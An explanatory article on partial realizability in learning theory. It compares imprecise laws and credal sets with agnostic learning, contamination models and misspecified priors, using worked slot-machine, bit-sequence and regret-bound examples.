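# Partial realizability compared with agnostic learning, contamination models and approximately correct priors

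## Learners, hypothesis classes and sets of probabilities

Partial realizability is an assumption in learning theory, the mathematical study of how programs and other agents can improve their predictions and decisions with experience. A learner starts with a set of candidate descriptions of its environment, and much of the theory assumes that one of them is exactly right. Partial realizability is the weaker assumption that one candidate is correct about whatever it describes, though it may leave much of the environment undescribed. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) introduced the phrase for a middle position between assuming that the true description is among the candidates and assuming nothing about the environment.

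Statisticians and learning theorists have other ways of coping with a wrong model, some of them much older. Comparing these approaches requires a few terms, and a slot machine can illustrate most of them.

### The learning loop

A learner and its environment interact in rounds. In each round the learner chooses an action, the environment returns an outcome, and a known rule assigns a reward to the action and outcome. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, write 𝒜 for the set of actions, 𝒪 for the set of outcomes, r(a, o) for the reward, which lies between 0 and 1, and T for the number of rounds. The environment is a function that maps the history so far and the latest action to a probability distribution over outcomes. A round can cover a whole episode, with a complete plan as the action and the record of everything that happened as the outcome.

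The simplest interesting case is the two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers. Suppose the left lever pays 1 with probability 0.6, the right lever pays 1 with probability 0.5, and the pulls are independent. A player who knew these probabilities would always pull the left lever and could expect to win 600 over 1,000 rounds. Without knowing them, the player has to use some pulls to learn about them.

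What such a player can learn depends on the *hypothesis class*, the set of candidate descriptions of the environment that the learner starts with. For the bandit, it might contain just two hypotheses, one with the figures above and one with the two levers exchanged. A *prior* assigns each hypothesis a probability before any data arrive. If each hypothesis starts at 0.5 and the first pull of the left lever pays, Bayes's rule raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.5), or about 0.55. Further pulls will move it towards 0 or 1.

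The no-free-lunch theorems of learning theory rule out a hypothesis class so large that nothing could fall outside it, as *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* points out. A learner that treats every conceivable environment as equally possible learns nothing from its data, so every learner must leave some environments out from the start. The essay introduces infra-Bayesianism, the research programme that Kosoy and Appel have built around sets of probabilities.

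A learner's *regret* is the total reward of a *benchmark*, the performance chosen for comparison, minus the learner's own total reward, usually in expectation. If the benchmark is the informed player, each pull of the right lever adds 0.1 to the regret. A learner that alternates between the levers has a regret of 50 after 1,000 rounds and 500 after 10,000, so its average regret per round stays at 0.05. If regret instead grows like the square root of T, the average per round tends to zero, which is what theorists usually mean when they call a problem learnable. The definition allows other benchmarks, and the choice can greatly affect the regret.

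### Realizability and why it fails

*Realizability* is the assumption that one hypothesis in the class describes the environment exactly. *On the Relation between Realizable and Nonrealizable Cases* (2010) traces the realizable case back to Laplace, who considered how to predict the tosses of a biased coin. His hypotheses are all the possible biases, all equally likely at the start. After h heads in n tosses, the predicted probability of heads on the next toss is (h + 1)/(n + 2). If the tosses are independent and the bias is fixed, this probability converges to the bias.

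A prior over a countable class has a *grain of truth* when it gives the true hypothesis a positive probability, however small. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem on the merging of opinions then guarantees that the learner's predictions come to match what happens. The guarantee covers only the course of action the learner follows, so a gambler who gives up on the right lever early may stay wrong about it for good. If the prior gives the true hypothesis probability zero, it is *misspecified* and the guarantee no longer holds.

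There are two main reasons to expect the truth to be missing from a learner's hypothesis class. The first is that a learner has to be able to compute with all its hypotheses, so each of them must be simpler than the learner itself, while the physical world is far more complex than any agent in it. Appel and Kosoy note that an exact description of the real world as a system of states and transitions would need an astronomical number of states. Kosoy told the podcast AXRP (2021) that Bayesian agents hold "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity", since they assign it probability one.

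A reader of *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* objected that a learner can sometimes identify a process it could never simulate. Suppose an unknown function gives each network a number, which is either always the size of the largest group of points that are all linked to one another or always the size of the largest group with no links. Both are infeasible to compute for large networks in general. But the learner can submit a network of n points in which every pair is linked. The first function gives n and the second gives 1, so one query identifies the function. The reply on the same page was that the example is valid but contrived, because nobody is likely to find a class that people can write down, that a learner can feasibly learn, and that also contains an exact description of the universe. That seems right, and it means the difficulty lies more in the class as a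 whole than in the complexity of any single hypothesis.

The other reason is that the environment may contain agents that predict the learner. The learner cannot in general predict them in turn, because it would then have a perfect model of itself and could always act against that model's predictions. Game theorists know a precise version of this as the *grain of truth problem*. Two players each assume that the other's strategy comes from some class, but the strategy that does well against everything in the class may lie outside it, and a player who adopts that strategy makes the other's assumption false. The problem, which goes back to Kalai and Lehrer, is to find a broad class of strategies that contains the best responses to its own members.

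Researchers disagree about whether it has been solved. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, construct such a class using a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that may themselves call the oracle. The class contains every computable strategy, and they present it as a full solution. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, mention this line of work as progress but still list the problem as open. The disagreement may be about what counts as a natural class. The strategies that Wyeth and colleagues construct are limit-computable, which means that a program can approximate them ever more closely but cannot determine how close the approximation is.

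### Credal sets and lower expectations

If no hypothesis can describe everything, a hypothesis might describe only a part and explicitly leave the rest unspecified. This can be done with a *credal set*, a nonempty, closed, convex set of probability distributions. Credal sets are older than their use in learning theory, and Kosoy and Pathak credit the name to Levi and the general theory of such sets to Walley. Convexity means that the set contains every mixture of its members, so anyone who considers two distributions possible must also consider it possible that a coin toss decides between them. Closedness means that the set includes its boundary.

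A credal set over two outcomes is an interval of probabilities, while one over three outcomes can be any closed convex region of a triangle. Kosoy gives the example of all distributions on three outcomes in which each outcome has probability at least 0.1. This set fits any process that the learner observes through a noisy sensor which, with probability 0.3, reports one of the three outcomes uniformly at random, whatever the process does.

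The *lower expectation* of a quantity is its smallest expected value over the credal set:

E̲[f] = min { E_P[f] : P in the credal set }

If a coin's chance of heads lies somewhere in [0.4, 0.7], a bet that pays 1 on heads has a lower expectation of 0.4, the smallest expected payment possible in that range. A bet that pays 1 on tails has a lower expectation of 0.3, since its worst case is a chance of heads of 0.7. The two lower expectations add up to 0.7, although a person who holds both bets is certain to receive 1. Lower expectations do not add the way ordinary expectations do, because each bet has its own worst case.

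An interval also differs from a probability distribution over the bias. A Bayesian who considers every value between 0.4 and 0.7 equally likely will average them to get 0.55, and will therefore pay 0.50 for the bet on heads. The credal set assigns no weights to these values. It allows for someone swapping the coin between tosses, possibly in response to earlier bets, so it guarantees only an expected payout of at least 0.4 on each toss.

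To bring actions back in, let a hypothesis assign a credal set of outcome distributions to each action. Such a hypothesis is called an *imprecise law*, or law for short, and an environment satisfies it if the outcome distributions always lie in the sets the law assigns. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe its own movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but the people around it can be described only by a set of distributions, and their behaviour may depend on what the robot has done to them before.

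In the resulting game, as Kosoy and Pathak describe it, an *adversary* first selects the true law from the class and keeps it hidden. In each round, the learner picks an action, the adversary picks any distribution from the credal set for that action, and the learner sees an outcome drawn from that distribution and collects the reward. The adversary is a device for stating guarantees, and real environments may be much more favorable. Diffractor and Vanessa call the adversary Murphy in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*.

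The natural benchmark for this game is the *maximin value*, the best reward per round that someone could guarantee by knowing the law but not how the environment will behave within it. The two levers show how much the choice of benchmark matters. Suppose the right lever pays with probability 0.5, as before, and the law specifies only that the left lever's probability lies in the interval [0.4, 0.7]. The lower expectation is 0.5 for the right lever and 0.4 for the left, so the maximin value is 0.5, and pulling the right lever secures it. Suppose also that the left lever actually pays with probability 0.7 throughout. A learner that pulls the right lever 1,000 times earns about 500. Its regret is zero against the maximin value but 200 against the best action for the actual environment.

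### A sequence with half a rule

A recurring example is an infinite sequence of bits, numbered from 1, in which every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it. The odd-numbered bits follow no rule that the learner can express. For instance, they might record which computer programs eventually halt, a sequence that no program can generate. The learner sees the bits one at a time and tries to predict the next. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) remark in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* that any child would quickly notice the pattern and predict the even-numbered bits correctly.

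No single computable probability distribution describes this sequence exactly, since any such distribution also commits itself about the odd bits. A credal set can express the rule and stop there: it contains every distribution over sequences that gives the rule probability one. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, writes hypotheses of this sort as a lower and an upper bound on the probability that the next bit is 1. Before an even bit the two bounds coincide, at 0 if the preceding bit was 0 and at 1 if it was 1. Before an odd bit they are 0 and 1, which excludes nothing. A bet that pays 1 if the next even bit repeats its predecessor therefore has lower expectation 1, and a bet on the value of the next odd bit has lower expectation 0. (Bounds of 0 and 1 at every position would also give a true law, but an empty one, so the assumption of partial realizability has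 to ask for a law that is informative.)

Problems of this kind are common. Lattimore and colleagues give the example of a program that reads handwriting. The sequence alternates between images of characters and their correct labels, and the labels depend on the images in a fairly simple way even if no simple process generates the images. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) uses the task of telling black-and-white films from colour films. The classifier should be easy to learn, but a realistic probability distribution over films would be enormously complex, and it is unclear what "realistic" would mean.

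Solomonoff induction is an idealised Bayesian predictor that weighs all computable hypotheses and favours those with short programs. Whether it learns the even bits in this example remained an open question for six years. Lattimore and colleagues found that it does if its predictions are rescaled so that the probabilities of 0 and 1 sum to one. Without rescaling, the predictor reserves some probability for the sequence ending, and for some sequences that obey the rule, its probability for the correct even bit falls short of 1 by a fixed margin infinitely often. Kusum explains that the odd bits in these sequences are chosen using the predictor's own forecasts. The odd bits can therefore worsen predictions of the even bits, at least when they depend on the learner's forecasts.

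### Four responses to a wrong model

*Agnostic learning* does not assume that any hypothesis is true, and the learner is measured against the best hypothesis in a class. Huber's *contamination model* assumes that the data come from a distribution in the class, altered by at most a stated fraction. A Bayesian can also update as usual with a prior that contains only an approximation of the truth. *Partial realizability* uses incomplete hypotheses and assumes that the environment satisfies at least one informative hypothesis among them.

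## What it means for an environment to satisfy an imprecise law

Partial realizability assumes that the environment satisfies an informative law, so the strength of the assumption depends on what counts as satisfying one. Appel and Kosoy give a short definition. Let θ be the environment, and let θ(h)(a) be the distribution of the next outcome when the learner takes action a after history h. Let M be a law, and let M(a) be the credal set that it assigns to action a. The environment is *consistent* with the law, in symbols θ ⊨ M, if

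θ(h)(a) ∈ M(a) for every history h and every action a.

A law is *true* if the actual environment is consistent with it.

The condition applies to each history separately, which leaves the environment a lot of freedom. The earlier law confines the left lever's chance of paying to [0.4, 0.7], so the lever may pay with probability 0.7 for a week and 0.4 afterwards. The probability may also drop to 0.4 after each win, or whenever the learner has pulled the lever three times in a row.

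Many people who use credal sets read them more narrowly. They assume that the data come from one fixed distribution and that the set expresses ignorance about which one, so anyone who learned the distribution would no longer need the set. *Data Models With Two Manifestations of Imprecision* (Fröhlich and Williamson, 2024) describes this common reading in order to depart from it. A lever with a fixed but unknown chance of 0.55 satisfies the law above, but so do all the drifting and reacting levers, and for those no amount of data will shrink the interval to a point.

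The condition also covers every action, including those the learner never takes, and it allows no violations, however small or rare. A lever that pays with probability 0.39 after even one history breaks the law. How much a rare violation harms the learner is a separate question.

### The guarantee

Write V(M) for the maximin value of a law M, which is the largest lower expectation of the reward that any action has under M. Appel and Kosoy define the regret of a learner π against M over T rounds as

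REG(π, M, T) = max { T · V(M) − E[total reward] : θ ⊨ M }

where the expectation is over the histories that π and θ produce together. Since the maximum runs over all consistent environments, a bound on this regret holds in each of them.

Now let a learner have regret of at most R against every law in its class, and put it in some environment θ. For each law M that θ satisfies, θ is one of the environments in the maximum, so

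E[total reward] ≥ T · V(M) − R.

The left side is the same whichever true law appears on the right. The inequality therefore holds for the true law with the highest maximin value, and dividing by T gives

E[average reward] ≥ max { V(M) : M in the class, θ ⊨ M } − R/T.

Whether R grows more slowly than T depends on the class. If it does, the last term vanishes, and the learner does at least about as well as someone who knew the most useful true law from the start. The learner doesn't need to find out which laws are true, and it may do much better if the environment is more favorable than the worst case.

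Researchers in adversarial reinforcement learning usually compare the learner with the best action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy use the maximin value, a less demanding benchmark, because of a known impossibility result. For a certain family of problems with set-valued transitions, regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode. This result does not apply to regret against the maximin value.

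### Several true laws at once

Suppose a learner's class contains two laws. Under the weaker law, the left lever's chance of paying is at least 0.4, and under the stricter law it is at least 0.6. Both laws fix the right lever's chance at 0.5. The laws are nested because the weaker one allows every distribution that the stricter one allows. The maximin value is 0.5 under the weaker law, which the right lever guarantees, and 0.6 under the stricter law.

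If the left lever always pays with probability 0.65, both laws are true and the better guarantee applies. A learner whose regret over 1,000 rounds is at most 50 against each law can then expect to win at least 550. If the left lever's probability of paying varies between 0.45 and 0.9, only the weaker law is true, and the guarantee falls to 450. The learner may well win more than that by pulling the left lever, but neither law guarantees it. If the left lever always pays with probability 0.3, both laws are false and the learner has no guarantee.

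Evidence for one ordinary hypothesis is evidence against its competitors. For example, a lever that pays with probability exactly 0.6 does not pay with probability exactly 0.4, so evidence for one figure counts against the other. With nested laws, however, no run of wins can count against the weaker law. A learner that only looked for a law that fits the data could therefore settle on the weaker one and pull the right lever forever. To have low regret against the stricter law, the learner has to act on that law until the left lever's win rate falls too far below 0.6.

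Every environment has a tightest true law, which assigns to each action a the smallest closed convex set containing the distributions θ(h)(a) for all histories h. Every other true law allows at least as much, because its sets are also closed and convex and must contain the same distributions. Therefore no true law can have a higher maximin value than the tightest one, under which each action's value is its lowest expected reward after any history. This limit is severe because a single unlikely history can determine it. For example, if a lever gives a reward with probability 0.9 after every history except one unlikely one, where the probability is 0, no true law can guarantee an expected reward above zero for that lever.

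If the learner's class doesn't contain the tightest law, the guarantee can miss what several true laws jointly imply. In a game where each outcome is 1, 2 or 3, suppose the learner wins 1 for naming the outcome in advance. One true law excludes the outcome 1 and another excludes the outcome 2, so the outcome is always 3 and naming 3 always wins. Yet each law alone has a maximin value of zero, because it leaves two outcomes open and the adversary can pick whichever one the learner did not name. A learner could therefore lose every round and still have zero regret against both laws. Adding the combined law to the class fixes this, but closing a large class under such combinations may make it much larger.

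Forecasting is easier in this respect. Kosoy proved that, for any countable class of such hypotheses, there is a forecaster whose predictions converge with probability one to every hypothesis in the class that is true. In the game above, the forecaster's probabilities for 1 and 2 must both tend to zero, so its probability for 3 tends to one, although no single law in the class implies this.

### The trivial law and the even bits

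Every environment satisfies the trivial law, which assigns the set of all distributions to every action, so partial realizability requires an informative law. The maximin value of the trivial law is the highest expected reward the learner can guarantee from the rules of the game alone. This is zero for the two levers and 0.3 in a game where the learner may decline to play and collect 0.3.

One natural condition for a law to be informative is that its maximin value is above this floor. A law can rule out a great deal and still fail this condition. Suppose a lamp on the slot machine changes colour between rounds, and a law gives the exact probability of each colour but leaves the payments open. The law would be very useful to someone paid to forecast the lamp, but useless to someone who can only pull levers. Whether a law is informative therefore depends on the reward as well as on the credal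 sets.

The law of the even bits requires each even bit to equal the bit before it, but in Appel and Kosoy's definition the set M(a) does not depend on the history. Putting two bits into each round solves this problem. The law then assigns to every action the set of distributions over 00, 01, 10 and 11 that give 01 and 10 probability zero. An action consists of a guess for the first bit and a guess for the second that may depend on the first bit's value. If each correct guess earns 0.5, the maximin value is 0.5, because guessing that the second bit repeats the first always earns 0.5, while the first guess may be wrong every time.

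Other versions of the definition do not need this device. For Kosoy, a hypothesis is a convex set of distributions over whole infinite sequences, and the environment satisfies it by belonging to the set. Kusum lets the interval change with the history. Kosoy also notes that, if the task is only to predict the next bit, the even-bits law is an instance of *sleeping experts*, an online learning setting in which some forecasters abstain in some rounds. Laws can also be incomplete in other ways. For example, when the outcomes are 0, 1, 2 and 3, a law may require the next number to be odd but leave open whether it is 1 or 3.

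### Violations that the learner never meets

A condition on every history seems too strong. Suppose a law gives the left lever a chance of at least 0.6 of paying, and this is correct unless someone pulls the right lever a hundred times in a row, after which the left lever never pays again. The law is false, but a learner that never pulls the right lever a hundred times in a row will never see the law violated, and it would be odd for that learner to lose its guarantee.

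The learner π keeps its regret bound in an environment θ that violates M only at histories and actions that π reaches with probability zero. To show this, we define a second environment θ′. Wherever θ(h)(a) lies in M(a), let θ′(h)(a) = θ(h)(a). Everywhere else, let θ′(h)(a) be some member of M(a), which exists because credal sets are nonempty. Then θ′ ⊨ M by construction, so the regret bound applies to θ′. The two environments differ only at these unreached histories and actions, so π produces the same distribution over histories and the same expected reward in both.

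But the argument depends on the learner. A different learner that tests one lever in long runs would trip the switch, and for that learner the violation is real. The guarantee therefore requires only that the law be consistent with everything this particular learner might observe, even if the law is false.

Diffractor and Vanessa first built their theory on sets of environments, but found that adding an environment to a set sometimes makes no observable difference. Suppose a set contains one environment that always returns outcome 0 and another that always returns outcome 1. A third environment returns 0 after the first action and 1 after the second. Whichever action the learner takes, the third environment returns the same outcome as one of the first two, so the learner cannot tell whether the set includes it. They therefore define a hypothesis by its *belief function*, which maps each policy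 to the set of distributions over histories that the policy might face. Appel and Kosoy's laws avoid the redundancy in this example, because a law that allows both outcomes after each action already allows the third environment.

### Whether data can show that a law holds

Data can be strong evidence against a law. If the left lever's chance of winning is always at least 0.6, then by Hoeffding's inequality the probability of 500 or fewer wins in 1,000 pulls is at most e^(−20), about two in a billion. This bound holds even if the chance drifts or reacts to earlier pulls, as long as it stays at least 0.6. A single pair of unequal bits refutes the even-bits law.

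Confirming that an environment satisfies a law is much harder. Suppose the lever wins 700 times in 1,000 pulls. This fits a law with a lower bound of 0.6, but it also fits a lever whose chance of winning alternates between 0.9 and 0.5, which breaks the law in half the rounds. Counting odd and even rounds separately will expose the alternation if it is regular, but not if it follows a rule that nobody thinks of testing. Fröhlich and Williamson distinguish two ways in which data from a set of distributions can depart from ordinary random sampling. The overall frequencies may fail to settle, or they may settle while the frequencies in some subsequence settle at a different value. The alternating lever departs only in the second way.

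Statisticians have tried to estimate lower probabilities directly. *Statistical inference with belief functions* (2026), a survey, describes an estimator that Walley and Fine proposed in 1982. After n observations, the estimate is the event's smallest relative frequency since observation k(n), where k(n) grows without limit as n does. Walley and Fine proved that the estimator succeeds in a certain limiting sense. Fröhlich and Williamson prove a negative result about it, though they regard the result as less troubling than it looks. One difficulty arises with the alternating lever, whose running frequency converges to 0.7. The estimate therefore converges to 0.7 too and doesn't reflect the rounds in which the chance is 0.5.

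This is acceptable if the learner's only goal is reward. A learner that has averaged 0.7 per round from the left lever has collected that reward whether or not the stricter law was true. But past data cannot guarantee anything about future rounds, because a law also covers every future history, and that part of it is always an assumption.

### Judging a single sequence

The definition of θ ⊨ M also assumes that the environment has probabilities. Suppose a slot machine reads wins and losses off a long printed list. Once the list exists, each outcome has probability 0 or 1, so the machine satisfies no law that confines the chance of a win to [0.4, 0.7], even if somebody produced the list by tossing a fair coin. The definition therefore seems unsuited to deterministic environments. Some researchers have instead asked when a single sequence of outcomes fits a set of probabilities, regardless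 of how the sequence was produced.

One answer uses a betting game that de Cooman and De Bock (2021), in *Randomness is inherently imprecise*, take from Shafer and Vovk. Before each bit, Forecaster announces an interval for the chance that it is 1. A ticket pays 1 if the bit is 1. Forecaster will buy tickets at the lower end of the interval and sell them at the upper end, so if the interval is [0.4, 0.7], an opponent called Sceptic can buy tickets at 0.7 and sell them at 0.4. Sceptic starts with one unit of money and may not borrow. The sequence of bits is *random* for the forecasts if no strategy from a specified countable family, such as the computable ones, makes Sceptic's wealth grow without bound.

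Several features of true laws also hold here. Every sequence is random for the interval [0, 1], which corresponds to the trivial law, because Sceptic can never make a profit at those prices. A sequence that is random for an interval is also random for every wider one. For most of the notions of randomness that de Cooman and De Bock study, the frequency of 1s in an infinite subsequence selected by a computable rule need not converge, but for any positive margin it must eventually stay within that margin of the interval. The printed list passes this test for [0.4, 0.7] if the coin tosses that generated it were typical.

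Unlike an environment, a sequence need not have a tightest description. De Cooman and De Bock give an example in which the intervals that make a sequence random have no smallest member. They also show that for any constant interval except the vacuous one, which excludes nothing, the random sequences form a *meagre* set, which is small in a topological sense, just as they do for a single probability. They conclude that the distinction between the vacuous interval and all others matters more than the one between exact and inexact forecasts. This supports the emphasis in partial realizability on excluding the trivial law.

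The betting account and the definition through distributions agree fairly well. De Cooman and De Bock prove that if the chances always stay within the forecast intervals, the resulting sequence is random for those intervals with probability one. In the other direction, *Randomness and imprecision* (2023) characterises one notion of randomness for interval forecasts as randomness for some compatible exact model. Under that notion, a sequence fits the intervals when it is a typical output of at least one environment that obeys them.

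Even an infinite sequence is not enough, though, to tell whether the probabilities behind it were imprecise. Persiau, De Bock and de Cooman (2022) show in *On the (dis)similarities between stationary imprecise and non-stationary precise uncertainty models* that for every interval with two distinct ends, there is an exact model whose chance changes over time and which has precisely the same random sequences. But the exact model is never computable, while the interval consists of two numbers. De Cooman and De Bock also found sequences that are random for a constant interval but not for any more precise computable forecast. The interval may therefore be the best description available to a learner that has to compute with its hypotheses.

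Another answer is based on frequencies. Richard von Mises defined the probability of an event as its limiting relative frequency in an infinite sequence, which leaves it undefined when there is no limit. In *Towards a Strictly Frequentist Theory of Imprecise Probability*, Fröhlich, Derr and Williamson (2023) instead take all the values to which the running frequencies keep returning, and derive lower and upper expectations from them. They note that no finite amount of data can refute the belief that frequencies will eventually converge, and they cite measurements in which frequencies stayed unstable over very long periods. They also prove the converse for finitely many outcomes, by showing how to construct a sequence that yields any given lower and upper expectations of the standard kind.

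The two accounts can give very different intervals. In the sequence made of one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, with each block twice as long as the last, the running frequency of 1s keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3, so the frequency account yields the interval [1/3, 2/3]. But the sequence is completely predictable, so Sceptic could grow rich at any prices strictly between 0 and 1, and the only interval for which the sequence is random is [0, 1]. Here θ ⊨ M agrees with the betting account, since an environment that produces these blocks gives each bit probability 0 or 1. Fröhlich and colleagues knowingly leave aside von Mises's second requirement, that no selection rule may change the frequencies. Their interval is right for someone who has to place the same bet in every round, but too narrow for someone who may choose when to bet.

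Neither account replaces Appel and Kosoy's definition when the learner chooses between actions. Regret depends on what both levers would have paid in the same rounds, but a record of the left lever's payouts doesn't show what the right lever would have paid.

### Names, and another use of "realisability"

The same idea has gone by several names. In 2017 Kosoy called a convex set of distributions an *incomplete model*. The same paper introduced "partially realizable" and also described the setting as "partially unrealizable", since an adversary may choose any member of the set. *Quasi-realizable* means the same and dates from when the programme was called quasi-Bayesianism. In 2020 Diffractor and Vanessa introduced infra-Bayesianism, and their belief functions superseded the earlier writing on incomplete models. Later work replaced the term "belief function" with *law*. Appel and Kosoy write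 *robust model*, after the robust Markov decision processes of reinforcement learning, and call a credal set an *imprecise belief*. Kusum has returned to "incomplete model".

"Belief function" is the most misleading of these terms, because statisticians had long used it for something unrelated to policies. In their usage, as *Statistical inference with belief functions* explains, a belief function is a special kind of lower probability, a function that assigns numbers to events.

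"Realisability" has a second meaning. *Generalising realisability in statistical learning theory under epistemic uncertainty* (Cuzzolin, 2024) studies classifiers, which map inputs to labels. For classifiers, realisability usually means that some classifier in the class has an expected error of zero. If the class is finite and the data are independent draws from one distribution, then with probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier that fits n training examples perfectly has an expected error of at most (log |H| + log(1/δ))/n, where |H| is the number of classifiers. With 1,000 classifiers, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this bound is about 1%.

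Cuzzolin considers the case where the training and test data may come from different distributions in one credal set. *Credal realisability* requires some classifier to be perfect under at least one distribution in the set. This is too weak for the usual proof, because the training data may come from another distribution, under which that classifier makes mistakes. *Uniform credal realisability* requires that for every distribution in the set some classifier is perfect, possibly a different one for each. But if the credal set consists of all mixtures of finitely many distributions, a classifier that is perfect under their equal mixture must be perfect under each of them, and therefore under every distribution in the set.

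In Cuzzolin's setting the credal set limits where the data can come from and the hypotheses are ordinary classifiers, whereas in partial realizability the hypotheses are made of credal sets. To connect the two, let M_c be the law that says every label is the one classifier c gives and puts no constraint on the inputs. Credal realisability means that Cuzzolin's set overlaps with M_c for some c in the class, while uniform credal realisability, at least in the finite case, means that it lies entirely inside one M_c. Partial realizability needs no such set in advance, only that the distributions that actually occur all lie inside one M_c.

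## What can be learned when only a law is true

Whether a learner's regret can grow more slowly than the number of rounds depends heavily on the form of the laws in its class. Two noiseless toy models by Kosoy show this. The laws are equations in one model and lower bounds in the other.

### Laws that state equations

Let each law be a vector h in a vector space X. For each action a and outcome o, the learner knows a linear map T(a, o), and o is possible after a exactly when T(a, o)h = 0. Many outcomes can satisfy this equation for the same h and a, and the adversary may pick any of them. As before, V(h) denotes the maximin value of h.

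For an example, imagine a slot machine with eleven dials. A setting of the dials is a vector a of length 1 with eleven coordinates. The machine makes a base payment of exactly h·a, where h is another vector of length 1 that the learner doesn't know, and adds a bonus. The adversary chooses the bonus, which can be anything from zero up to the amount that brings the total to 1. The learner sees both payments and keeps their sum. Under the law h the setting a guarantees h·a, so the best setting is a = h and the maximin value is 1. (The condition "base payment equals h·a" is linear once we append a constant 1 to h, which makes X a space of twelve dimensions.)

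The learner proceeds optimistically:

1. It keeps the set G of all laws that no outcome has contradicted so far.
2. It picks the law h in G with the highest maximin value and takes the action that guarantees this value under h.
3. It observes the outcome o and removes from G every law with T(a, o)h ≠ 0.

A round is a mistake if its reward is below V(h\*), where h\* is the true law. The number of mistakes is at most the dimension of X, however long the game lasts. Since h\* always stays in G, the law h that the learner picks has V(h) ≥ V(h\*), so the reward in a mistaken round is also below V(h). But V(h) is the smallest reward among the outcomes that h allows after this action, so h does not allow the observed outcome o, and T(a, o)h ≠ 0. T(a, o) sends every surviving law to zero, so h is not in the span of the surviving laws, and that span has a lower dimension than the span of G had before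 the round. The span of G starts with dimension at most dim X and loses at least one dimension with each mistake, so there can be at most dim X mistakes.

If h\* is not the zero vector, the dimension cannot fall below 1, and the limit improves to dim X − 1. The machine with eleven dials therefore allows at most 11 mistakes. Each mistake adds at most 2 to the regret, because payments lie between −1 and 1, so the total regret is at most 22.

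### Laws that state lower bounds

Now suppose the machine shows only the total payment. The learner still knows that the payment is at least h·a, the maximin value is still 1, and the adversary has the same freedom as before. But the law is now an inequality on what the learner sees.

The adversary can exploit this by giving a reward of 1 − ε whenever h·a ≤ 1 − ε. This reward rules out only the laws h′ with h′·a > 1 − ε, which form a small cap of radius √(2ε) around a on the sphere. If the sphere has dimension d, covering it takes on the order of ε^(−d/2) such caps, and the learner loses ε in every round until it chooses an a in the cap around h.

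Unit vectors with eleven coordinates form a sphere of dimension d = 10. For ε = 0.02 the radius of a cap is 0.2, and ε^(−d/2) is 50⁵, or 312.5 million, but that expression omits a constant factor. A cap actually covers about one part in 82 million of the sphere, so no learner can be sure of finding the right cap in fewer than 82 million rounds. Every setting outside the cap pays 0.98, so the replies give no hint of where to look, and the learner does no better than if it had fixed its list of settings in advance. If h is random, a million rounds give it a chance of about 1.2% of ever landing in the cap, whereas 11 mistakes were enough when it could see the base payment.

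The learner loses only 0.02 per round in the meantime. If the game lasts T rounds, the adversary's best choice of ε is of order T^(−2/d), and the total regret is then of order T^(1−2/d). For d = 10 this is T^0.8. The average regret still tends to zero, but halving it takes 2^(d/2) times as many rounds, which is 32 times for d = 10 and about 10¹⁵ times for d = 100. In infinitely many dimensions, the average regret need not fall.

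Weakening a hypothesis can make a learnable problem unlearnable, because the weaker hypothesis can be much harder to test. "This setting yields a reward of at least 0.6" is true in more environments than "this setting yields a reward of 0.6", so anyone worried about a wrong model will prefer it. But an adversary can conceal which law is true by giving more reward than the law requires.

This matters only when there are many actions. With two actions, or twenty, standard algorithms for adversarial bandits earn nearly as much as the best fixed action in hindsight, with regret of order √T. That action always earns at least the maximin value, so lower bounds on a few actions are easy enough to learn. Learning becomes difficult when the learner cannot try every action and has to infer from the results of one what others would yield.

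### Noisy outcomes

Real outcomes are noisy, so a single outcome rarely contradicts a law. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024, a master's thesis; journal version Kosoy, 2025) extends the equality model to noisy outcomes. Its laws constrain the *expected* outcome through equations that are linear both in the law and in the outcome.

One example in the thesis is a town where residents drive from their neighbourhood either to the beach or to the cinema, and a third road crosses both routes. The learner sets the traffic lights each day to keep the total waiting time low. The expected number of leisure trips is constant, but how they divide depends on the weather and the films showing, so the law fixes only the sum. If a light is red for 60 seconds out of 120, a driver waits 15 seconds on average. If the town shortens the red phase to 40 seconds on the beach road and lengthens it to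 80 on the cinema road, the average waits become about 7 and 27 seconds. In the worst case everybody then goes to the cinema and waits 27 seconds on average, so the maximin setting treats the two roads alike. Ordinary bandit theory does not cover this problem well, because the traffic follows no fixed distribution, there are infinitely many possible settings, and drivers may change their habits abruptly when a light's setting passes some threshold.

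The algorithm is again optimistic. It keeps a set of plausible laws, picks the one with the highest maximin value, and repeats the corresponding action until the average outcome is precise enough to cut the set down substantially. Then it picks again. Since the laws come from a space of finite dimension, the set can shrink substantially only a limited number of times before it is too thin to matter. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret is at most of order

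D_Z² · D_W^(5/6) · (R/S) · √T,

where D_Z is the dimension of the space of laws and D_W is the number of equations in a law. R plays a role similar to the condition number of a matrix.

The solutions of a law's equations form a flat surface, such as a line or a plane, that passes through the set of possible outcomes. S is the sine of the angle at which this surface meets the boundary of that set. When the angle is very small, S is close to zero, and a tiny error in the surface's position moves the intersection a long way. Kosoy proved that any bound of this form must depend on both S and R.

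The proof for S uses the sphere again. In a certain family of examples, as S tends to zero, the equations turn into inequalities, and regret against unit vectors with D coordinates must grow at least like T^((D−3)/(D−1)). For D = 11 this is T^0.8, the same rate as for the machine that hides its base payment. So equations that are barely transversal are almost as hard to learn as inequalities.

The square root also improves to a logarithm when the class has a positive *gap*. Roughly, this means that whenever a bad action looks best under an overoptimistic law, the outcomes that law predicts for the action differ clearly from those the true law allows. The learner then notices its error quickly.

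### How much can a learner lose without noticing?

The linear classes are a special case. Appel and Kosoy looked for a quantity that determines whether an arbitrary class of laws is learnable. They adapted the *decision-estimation coefficient* of Dylan Foster and colleagues from the theory of ordinary bandits. The coefficient is based on the idea that in each round a good learner should either earn a high reward or learn something.

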